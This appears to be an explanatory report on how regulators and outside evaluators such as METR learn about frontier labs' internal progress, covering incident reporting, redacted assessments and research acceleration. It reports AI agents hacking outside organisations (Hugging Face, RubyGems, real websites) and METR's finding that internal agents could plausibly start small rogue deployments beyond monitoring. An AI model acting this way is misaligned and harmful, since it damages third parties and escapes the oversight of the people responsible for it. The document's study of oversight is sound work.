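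In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests may have been part of the August round, since Virkkunen described both in much the same terms.

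A request for information is the AI Office's mildest power. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who, on 11 September, raised the possibility of recalling models "in extreme cases". By early December the Commission had apparently not recalled a model, fined a lab or ordered a compulsory evaluation. The AI Office has yet to show that it can check what a lab tells it, though four months is a short time for a regulator, and an investigation normally has to gather information before it can lead to a fine.

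OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, which California had judged to be below its own reporting threshold. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones.

OpenAI filed no formal report about an earlier incident, in which its agents had infiltrated RubyGems, a public registry of software packages. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026) reports that the registry suspended new accounts for four days in May and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI said its agents had been doing harmless tasks. Outside security researchers made the incident public on 11 September, and OpenAI had confirmed its agents' involvement by 12 September. If the breach was serious and OpenAI learned of it only on 12 September, the code's five-day deadline expired on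 17 September. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission had confirmed it had received no formal report.

The same article suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The company could defend that interpretation, since neither the Act nor the code defines the term clearly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report. The AI Office could change this fairly easily by publishing examples of incidents it expects companies to report, including some in which nobody was hurt and some involving unreleased models.

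## What outside evaluators found inside the labs

METR, an outside evaluator, has published more about the pace of research inside a lab than any government has, although the EU's AI Office can demand documents from a lab and METR can only ask for them. METR gathers this evidence through high-access assessments, in which an evaluator sees a lab's non-public data and interviews its staff. The lab chooses whether to allow an assessment and usually has some control over what the evaluator publishes.

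### The Frontier Risk Report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the labs between 16 February and 16 March could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against security and monitoring.

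Each lab gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning. The labs also supplied non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress. METR then wrote a private report for each lab. The labs marked which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

The labs approved the release of their own information, but not the report itself. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some reports for approval. The pilot also assessed companies instead of individual models, so METR can repeat it on a regular schedule, regardless of when labs release models.

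The terms still favoured the labs. Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the use of its information, and a lab with alarming data would have had the most reason to do so. Four companies stayed to the end, but readers can't tell whether a fifth dropped out.

Labs could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It acknowledges that the report omits, without notice, some interesting details that support its main claims. METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. This probably helped persuade four competitors to take part, but it means a government can't learn from the report which of them was moving fastest.

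One reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems a fair description of the pilot. By the autumn, Anthropic's need for an evaluator had grown because it had publicly committed to stronger outside assessment.

### The terms at Anthropic

In an earlier review in October 2025, METR examined Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by AI and judged that the company's public reasons for the redactions justified them on balance.

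In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released without submitting it to Britain's AISI. METR had access to the model for ten business days, could see its reasoning, and ran a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

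By then METR had started a larger study at Anthropic of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The table compares the terms of the three assessments.

| Assessment | METR's access | The lab's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Each lab's best internal model; non-public data | Could redact its own information or leave silently |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September 2026 | The model, for ten business days; benchmark scores, a questionnaire and one interview | Could review and edit METR's draft |
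| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data; about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |

The study ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a year of one person's work over the eleven weeks. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. Donations fund METR, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

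METR called its access to Anthropic's research data unprecedented. Its list of what it received, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, consists of:

- metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning
- training compute in each of those areas
- benchmark scores for internal models
- Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work
- forecasts of a future model's metrics
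- interviews with relevant staff

METR also saw figures on staffing and AI use, and read the private version of the August risk report. Anthropic could turn down individual requests.

Accounts of the study differ on whether METR tried the unreleased models itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR lacked "unrestricted access" to them, which could suggest it had some access. Brinsa writes that METR neither requested nor received access to try them. METR's own list supports Brinsa's account, since it includes scores for internal models but no use of the models themselves. METR therefore could not rerun Anthropic's tests on those models or look for signs that a score was misleadingly high.

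METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, but METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. This rule is better for readers than the one in the Frontier Risk Report because METR can tell them which conclusions they can't check.

Anthropic let METR's highest-level conclusions about risk be shared freely, but used its right to withhold details and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details were confidential and could help rival developers speed up.

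In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that the company had gone further and begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said evaluators would see more than the public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic wants its evaluators to have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. As far as outsiders can tell, METR meets the equity and financial conditions, but a study like this one requires the company's cooperation.

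### How much faster Anthropic is improving

METR's best public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. METR found that AECI scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution of task difficulty. Other reasonable assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

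Lewis raised this problem of unequal units about all measures of AI capability, and it makes a large difference here. In the invented example, if points at the top of the scale should count for two-fifths less than AECI gives them, the 19 points shrink to about 11 and the speed-up almost disappears, even though each model's correct answers are unchanged. Someone who saw only the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would think METR had ruled this out.

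A third estimate, which includes models from other developers, is lower, at 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two explanations. The earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and put the true speed-up closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case competitors' scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 is the better estimate. It is also possible that other labs sped up less.

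METR judged overall that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment agreed. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. A year's worth of progress at the earlier pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace, six months at twice the pace, and four months at three times.

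The finding also applies only to "well-specified tasks". Most of the benchmarks have answers that someone can mark right or wrong, and in METR's own tests in November, models were weaker at judgement. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast at clearly defined work but more slowly at choosing what research to do.

### What the internal models added

Anthropic's public models alone could support a less worrying explanation. Mowshowitz writes that the public record could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. He had always been sceptical of this explanation, and he thinks the internal models rule it out.

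Later models help show whether a jump in scores was a one-off or the start of faster progress. Suppose that scores used to rise by 10 points a year, and one model then arrives 8 points above the trend. A model built six months later should score about 5 points higher still if the jump was a one-off, but about 10 points higher if the pace has doubled. Nobody can tell these cases apart on the day of the jump, and the public has to wait for the next release. Anthropic already had the next models and shared their scores with METR.

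METR dated each model by the day most Anthropic employees could first use it, because a model the company never released has no release date. This also avoids the distortion that delayed releases cause in charts of public models.

The estimated speed-up rose from about 1.7, in Anthropic's system card for a Haiku model, to 1.9, and Mowshowitz attributes the rise to the newer internal models added since. These models also led METR to think that a lasting change in the trend was more plausible than a single jump.

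Anthropic's progress may have been fairly slow just before late 2025, which would make any later increase look larger, and the extra data points can't fix that. If its normal pace in the invented example was 12 points a year instead of 10, then 19 points a year is a speed-up of only 1.6 times instead of 1.9. OpenAI's record of pretraining loss has the same weakness.

### How much of it is due to AI

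The most obvious ordinary reason for a lab to speed up is that it bought more chips. Outsiders argued for months about whether an unusually large training run explained Mythos, but they had no good figures for its compute. METR saw Anthropic's compute data and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This may be the most valuable result of METR's access, because estimates based on satellite images and prices could not have settled the question.

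The remaining explanations for the speed-up are harder to separate, and staff had no consensus on how much was due to AI. One researcher told METR that some experiments used to be skipped because coding up an idea took a day or two, and that staff now tried far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before. This calculation simply adds the effects of the different causes, but they may interact, since new staff are more productive when they have good AI tools.

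METR's 80% figure also leaves out some of AI's contribution. AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code by the end of the earlier period, and the figure covers only what has changed since then. METR called the estimate subjective and substantially uncertain, and it has much weaker support than the finding that progress sped up. But someone still has to judge AI's role, because Anthropic's early-warning threshold requires both a doubling of the pace and a plausible case that AI caused it.

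For now AI mostly assists human researchers, though staff had begun to see it work more autonomously in some parts of model training. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If that is right, it matters more for takeoff than the present speed, because a lab that has doubled its pace may not be able to double it again if it runs short of compute or good ideas.

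### Why staff reported a twelvefold gain

The assessment's largest and least reliable number comes from informal polls on Anthropic's Slack, where staff voted with emoji reactions. In October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. Brinsa notes that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

The poll was about personal productivity, whereas METR was estimating how fast the company's models improve. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail. People are also poor judges of their own speed, and an emoji vote does not correct for this.

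Even a real twelvefold gain need not contradict METR's estimate of about two. In Cotra's rough formula, progress in methods grows with the square root of researchers' labour if the compute for experiments stays on its old path. Twelve times the labour then improves methods √12 times as fast, or about 3.5. If methods supplied half of past progress and compute supplied the other half, the overall speed-up is

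(1 + 3.5) / 2 ≈ 2.2.

Under Kwa's rule, by contrast, a lab's pace rises with the 0.55 power of its researchers' speed. A twelvefold gain in researchers' speed would make the lab's pace 3.9 times as fast, and doubling the pace would require researchers to work only about 3.5 times as fast. If Kwa is right, either the staff greatly overestimated their gains or METR's estimate is too low. The poll can't show which formula is better, so it adds little to what METR learned from the scores.

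### What a reader can check

METR included a table in the assessment that separates the important evidence it could discuss from the important evidence it could not. The table and notes in the text together describe every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. Other evaluators should copy this practice because it lets readers see roughly where the gaps are. But METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

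The main findings differ a lot in how much an outsider can verify.

| METR's finding | What a reader can check | What a reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The trend on METR's published chart, and how other assumptions change it | Anthropic's scores for its internal models |
| Overall progress is about twice as fast | Whether the AECI results are consistent with this | How METR weighed the redacted evidence |
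| Faster growth in training compute is not the cause | Only rough outside estimates of compute | Anthropic's compute data and METR's reading of it |
| AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration | A few remarks from interviews | METR's judgement between competing causes |
| No obvious bottleneck in the next year | Very little | METR's analysis, which Anthropic largely withheld |

The findings that matter most for takeoff are at the bottom of the table, where readers can check least. Mowshowitz particularly regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. He also reads METR as implying that AECI is only the part of the case it was allowed to present, and that the redacted part is stronger. That may be true, but readers can't test it. Someone relying only on the public evidence could reasonably settle on a figure below two.

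Six weeks before the assessment came out, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, proposed a standard for such work. She argued that outside scientists will generally have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but as far as possible they should be able to read the evidence and judge hard scientific questions for themselves. One reason is that readers could then tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. Her example was METR's August report on the Hugging Face break-in, which described its methods but not the prompts or code behind them. She thought a careful reader could interpret that report about as well as she could.

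The November assessment falls well short of this standard. METR more or less concedes this, writing that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." METR reported Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, although a year earlier it had called the company's redactions justified on balance.

There are still decent reasons to trust METR's judgement. It had publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the evidence in the February risk report, and in November it thought the company might already have crossed its own warning threshold. Its staff also don't seem to have been trying to find this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

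Anthropic had incentives to show fast progress. It was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in, and investors tend to like fast progress. On 12 September, a month into the study, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and evidence of rapid acceleration supports that argument. Nothing suggests that Anthropic gave METR misleading data. But Anthropic ran the tests on its internal models, could decline requests and chose which evidence the public would see. METR had no power to compel disclosure, so it could have missed a bias in what it received.

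Full publication would not have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote after publication that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much."

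## What labs know that outsiders must infer

METR's study let one outside group see data that other outsiders have to estimate. Labs keep six main kinds of information about their progress private: which models they have, how training is going, how they divide their compute, what new methods they have found, how much of the research AI does, and what has gone wrong. Outsiders have a proxy for each, but some are much worse than others.

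Much of this is openly known inside a lab. Anthropic (2025) redacted parts of its pilot report on sabotage, but its technical employees could still read them.

### Internal models and release delays

A lab knows when its staff began using each model. Anthropic gave the date for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to check that the model wouldn't damage internal systems. Selected partners got the model on 7 April, 42 days later. The public got no model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released the newer Claude Fable 5. That was 105 days after staff first had Mythos Preview.

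Anthropic's February risk report covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, as METR noted in its updated review. By March, Anthropic's staff had already moved on to a newer model, so anyone who relied on the report then had outdated information.

For other models, outsiders can often establish only a minimum for the delay before release. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it did not plan to release anything as good at mathematics for several months. On 14 August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities.

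| Model | In the lab's hands by | Released | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's mathematics model | 19 July 2025 | Not planned for several months | Several months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, to selected partners | 42 days |
| First public model of the Mythos class | 24 February 2026 (Mythos Preview) | 9 June 2026 (Fable 5) | 105 days |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | 15 July 2026 | No plans as of 14 August 2026 | At least 30 days |
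| GPT-6 Astra | 14 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 (system card) | At least 20 days |

Only the two rows that start on 24 February measure the delay from the day staff got a model. Delays measured from the end of training are longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after pretraining ended in August 2022, but it spent part of that time finishing the model.

The time that outside testers spend with a model gives another minimum for how long the lab has had it, since the model must exist before the lab can hand it over. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the published figures and warned that many tested models have none. Britain's AISI may get a week or two with a model, which does little to show whether the lab's staff had it for one month or four.

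These dates also matter for safety. METR has argued that before any customer has access to a powerful model, thieves can steal it, staff can misuse it, and the model can pursue unintended goals.

### How much progress a delay hides

If ability doubles at a steady rate, the factor by which the best internal model exceeds the best public one is

hidden factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time).

The table applies this to METR's time horizons, using its latest doubling time of 3.6 months and its older one of seven.

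| Delay | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Three months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Six months | 3.2 | 1.8 |

METR's longest horizon for a public model in November was 27 hours. If a lab had a model three months ahead of that one, its internal horizon would be just under 50 hours, and with a six-month lead it would be about 86 hours. The table also shows that the same delay produces a larger gap between internal and public models when progress is faster, so the gap can widen without labs becoming more secretive.

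People who follow METR's chart also have to wait for METR to test the model. METR added Mythos Preview on 8 May, 73 days after the lab's staff began using it. At the faster rate, that lag leaves the chart behind by a factor of about 1.6 in time horizon.

Brinton found an average gap of about five AECI points between Anthropic's internal and public models. Mowshowitz treats 1.5 points as about a month of progress, so five points would be a little over three months. This roughly matches the 105 days between Mythos Preview's internal debut and Fable 5.

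All of this assumes that internal models are further along the same trend as public ones, which may be wrong. An early internal version can be less polished than the product customers get, in which case the calculation overstates what staff can do with it. A lab can also build a model specifically for its own research. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 scored only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on AECI, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that Anthropic didn't train Model 2 in the full range of general skills. A general index would have shown only a small advance, even though the model was much better at the work most relevant to takeoff.

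Outsiders can misjudge the trend if the delay between internal access and release changes. Suppose a lab releases one model a month after staff get it, and a year later releases another that staff have had for four months. The releases are twelve months apart, but staff got the models nine months apart. If horizons inside the lab double every 3.6 months, the second model's horizon is 2.5 doublings longer than the first's. Outsiders would spread those doublings over twelve months, calculate a doubling time of 4.8 months, and wrongly conclude that progress had slowed.

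### Training measurements and forecasts

A lab learns about a model's abilities before its staff can use the model. Anthropic wrote that "early indications in the training" of Mythos Preview suggested very strong general capabilities, which is why it arranged the 24-hour review. Labs also forecast the next model's results, and METR saw some of these forecasts at Anthropic. The pretraining losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 describe past models, so they are less useful for anticipating new ones.

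Outsiders' best substitute is to extend the public trend. This works well while progress is steady but fails when progress suddenly jumps, which is when an accurate estimate matters most. Mythos Preview, for example, was well above the earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* puts the jump at more than eight months of progress in two months, so extending the old trend over those two months would have missed about six months' worth of progress.

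Labs can also be wrong about their next model, but they base their forecasts on a partly trained version of it, while outsiders have to base theirs on the last model released.

### The division of compute

Chan and colleagues think labs probably track their compute carefully, because they need to control costs and large pretraining runs require months of planning and dedicated hardware. Outsiders can estimate how labs divide their compute among different uses only from reported spending, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI.

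That estimate doesn't separate out the compute a lab uses to run AI systems for its own staff and research, which is the part most relevant to takeoff. Suppose a lab uses 50 of its 100 units of compute for research, with 5 running AI agents and 45 going to training and experiments. If it then moves 15 units from training and experiments to agents, the agents have four times as much compute, but the outside estimate for research is still 50 units.

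Even the lab's own figures would need careful interpretation. If models became more efficient to run, the same number of agents would use less compute, so their share of compute could fall while AI was doing more of the work.

### New methods

Labs reveal little about how they build their best models. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* lists Mythos 5's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

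Outsiders can judge the value of a lab's secrets by how long developers without them take to catch up. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gap was about eight points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This suggests that secret methods give a lead of months rather than years.

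The estimate compares only released models. If the leading lab's staff have a model 42 to 105 days before outsiders do, the open developers are really about five and a half to seven and a half months behind. A rival can also catch up without discovering the same method, by finding another one, using more compute or training its model on the closed model's answers.

### How much of the research AI does

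Labs can see which tasks their staff give to AI. According to Axios, Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that staff used Mythos 5 and Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and data generation. Outsiders cannot see some of this work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. One participant from a frontier lab was using internal tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks on which a lab trains future models, which was far more than he could have made by himself.

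Code output is the best public proxy for how fast researchers work, but it is imprecise. Kwa calculated that Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer could mean that researchers work 2.8 times as fast or only 1.6 times as fast.

Outsiders can also test public models on research tasks, but this has become less reliable. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters that detect requests for help with frontier model development, such as building pretraining pipelines or designing AI chips. In Anthropic's apps, an older Claude Opus model answers those requests instead, while the API blocks them by default. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers, and it expected the filters to leave the vast majority of AI research unaffected. But an outsider who tests Fable 5 on the filtered tasks will learn about the filter or the older model rather than Fable 5's abilities. Anthropic's researchers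 have Mythos 5, the same model without those safeguards.

### Incidents nobody has reported

Labs monitor their internal AI agents and see misbehaviour that never becomes public. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described the cases it found in internal use as rare, at under 0.01% of completions (single responses from the model). That rate is hard to interpret without the total number of completions, since 0.01% of ten million would be a thousand cases.

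Outsiders rely on what labs disclose and what victims notice. The public learned only in September that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated RubyGems in May. A count of public incidents is therefore an out-of-date minimum. It can also rise just because labs look harder, as several did after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Proposed measures of research automation

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. The table shows who could collect each one and how sensitive they expect the information to be.

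| Measure | Who can collect it | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | Anyone, for released models | Low |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | Anyone who can pay skilled participants | Low to moderate |
| How often monitoring catches an AI told to sabotage research | Lab, or an evaluator it admits | Low to moderate |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | Anyone, for released models | Low to moderate |
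| Yearly fall in compute needed for a given score | Outsiders roughly; lab more accurately | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Lab | Low |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Lab | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Lab | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of human review | Lab | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Lab | Moderate to high |
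| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Outsiders for numbers; lab for performance | Moderate to high |
| Division of compute | Outsiders very roughly; lab accurately | High |
| Compute's share of research spending | Lab; outsiders roughly, from financial reports | Moderate |
| What AI may do without human approval | Lab | Moderate to high |

Outsiders can measure AI's capabilities much better than they can measure what AI is doing inside a lab. But even the lab may not have all of this information. Its accountants already know what it spends on compute and salaries, but it would need new software to track how researchers spend their time or how many defects AI-generated work contains. Tracking researchers' time would also require a way to protect their privacy.

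Each measure can mislead by itself. If a lab spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on everything else, compute is 75% of its research spending. If chip rental prices then rise by half and nothing else changes, compute's share rises to 82%, although AI is doing no more of the work than before. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measures together. For example, if a lab relies more on AI for important decisions while finding more defects in AI's work, it has a problem that neither measure would show alone.

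The measures could also miss the start of a takeoff. Suppose research consists of ten equally long steps done in sequence, and AI reduces the time for nine of them to almost nothing. Research becomes about ten times as fast, limited by the one step that people still do. Automating that step would remove the limit on speed, but a chart of the share of work that AI does would show only a rise from 90% to 100%, no larger than the rise from automating any other step.

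Toner and colleagues propose a similar list, in three groups. The first measures broad abilities: completing long tasks, coping with messy ones and learning new skills on the job. The second tests skills specific to AI research, ranging from engineering and running experiments to the harder work of having ideas and setting direction. Toner and colleagues knew of no tests for the two hardest levels. Outsiders can collect the first two groups of measures for released models.

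The third group consists of signs from inside the labs:

- how research spending divides among staff, compute and AI tools
- which kinds of researcher a lab hires or lays off
- how large and complex the tasks are that staff give to AI
- whether people keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't do
- how far internal models are ahead of public ones
- how fast training methods improve
- what researchers themselves think is changing

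Outsiders can learn something about hiring from job advertisements and professional networking sites, and can interview researchers who are willing to talk. They depend on the labs for the rest. Toner and colleagues mark three of the listed indicators as both especially easy to collect and especially valuable: the length of tasks AI can complete, the pace at which training methods improve, and researchers' impressions. Outsiders can fully measure only the first.

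They consider the gap between internal and public models easy to collect but don't rank it among the most valuable indicators. That ranking now seems too low, since a lab could report the gap with two dates and a test score for each model, and those figures would replace the guesswork in the calculation above.

### What labs don't know about themselves

Not every lab can accurately measure its own acceleration. In April, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". The model had saturated many of the tests with objective scores, which left Anthropic to look for acceleration in past results, a method it called highly noisy and backward-looking, and to ask staff for their impressions, which it called inherently subjective.

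In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in its pace. METR later thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July, five weeks after Mythos 5's release, had crossed the warning threshold. Both judgements drew on internal data, so better access to it doesn't guarantee agreement.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. METR noted that Anthropic's February conclusion about Opus 4.6 rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In an earlier survey, staff reported a median twofold speed-up from Claude Opus 4.5, but a participant in wunan's forum thread about the result said they would be surprised if the true gain was above 50%. Such doubts are reasonable because in METR's trial of early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made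 them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence about today's productivity, but people may still be poor judges of their own speed.

Labs also miss incidents, which is more worrying than ordinary secrecy because no disclosure law can make a lab report something it hasn't noticed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs, and broke into real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifier gap Anthropic disclosed in August lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

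Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other forms of internal use of frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

### Rivals and release pressure

Labs know little about one another. OpenAI, for instance, had to estimate Anthropic's computing power, much as Epoch AI does. A lab can measure its own acceleration without knowing whether its rivals have sped up as much. After its pilot with four companies, METR may have known more about the industry as a whole than any of them did, although only for early 2026.

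Competition also limits how long labs can keep models to themselves. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) calculates that the major labs together released a frontier model every 38 days in 2023, 29 days in 2024, 14 days in 2025 and 8 days in 2026. A lab that waits six months to release a model may lose customers to competitors.

However, these figures count releases across the whole industry and don't measure how long each lab had its model before releasing it. More labs releasing more models would shorten the interval between releases even if every lab waited as long as before to release its own. Some releases also don't advance the public frontier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes that model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. Anthropic's staff already had Model 2 by that date.

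Competition can also delay releases. Toner and colleagues suggest that a lab may keep its best model to itself for longer if automated research becomes important to its competitive advantage. Safety concerns also delayed the wider release of Mythos Preview and Astra.

For ordinary purposes, though, hidden models are probably not a serious concern. If release delays stay near those of Mythos Preview, a government could reasonably estimate what the leading lab has by adding one to four months of progress to the best public model. This method would fail if a lab stopped releasing its best models or sped up sharply, and outsiders might not notice either change for months.

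### What nobody knows

A lab knows when its staff got access to a model, how the model scored and how much compute went into it. With more effort, it could find out how its researchers spend their time or how often AI-generated code contains serious errors. But it can't observe how fast its research would have gone without AI, so METR could only judge how much of Anthropic's acceleration was due to AI.

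Nobody knows whether faster research will keep compounding. Toner and colleagues describe several possibilities. AI might automate more and more of the work, removing each bottleneck as it appears. It might automate much of the work, but progress might still level off because new discoveries become harder to make. People might remain the bottleneck in a few tasks that AI can't do, or they might keep finding new kinds of work that only they can do.

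These possibilities can look the same for a long time. At the workshop, people who expected slow progress could attribute models' trouble with a mouse and keyboard to limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could reply that the models just needed better software tools. Those expecting fast progress could take the automation of more research tasks as evidence that the rest would follow, while those expecting slow progress could answer that AI was doing the easy tasks first. Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle the dispute in advance.

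It is also unclear how far skill at AI research carries over to other work. An AI that learns from few examples might soon be good at biology or manufacturing, but one that needs a lot of data for each new field, or has to wait for physical experiments, would take longer. In that case a lab could automate most of its own research well before the effects reached the rest of the economy, and governments would have some time to respond if they knew about the automation.

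## Ways to get more information out, and the objections

The simplest way to learn what METR had to leave out of its November assessment is to ask Anthropic, and a committee of British MPs has done so twice. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Pip White, who runs Anthropic in Britain and Ireland. He asked for the complete report by 4 December or an explanation of each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*).

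White (2026) refused on the day of the deadline. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but that the missing material was "highly commercially sensitive" and could speed up other developers. Byrne had asked about each redaction, but White gave a single reason for all of them. White added, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work," and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

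Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a company with good reason not to publish something can still show it in confidence to a committee whose job is scrutiny. He added that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that labs put competition ahead of public safety. His point about confidentiality is stronger, since White explained in the letter why rivals shouldn't see the material but gave no reason to withhold it from MPs. As of 5 December, Anthropic had apparently not yet answered.

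If Anthropic refuses again, the committee's options are poor. A Commons committee can formally order people to produce papers, but it has little power to punish those who refuse, and its orders don't bind people abroad. In 2018 another committee obtained internal Facebook documents by giving such an order to an American businessman who happened to be visiting London. Anthropic has staff in Britain, but the evidence is probably in California.

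The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's interest in research speed is also recent. In September it invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to a session on AI security. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions about compulsory testing, incident reporting and competition between labs, but none about the speed of the labs' research.

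### Five routes

| Route | What it would reveal | Who would see it | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary publication | Whatever the lab selects | Everyone | The lab |
| Confidential reporting to government | What the law lists | Named officials | The lab, if the law lets it be vague |
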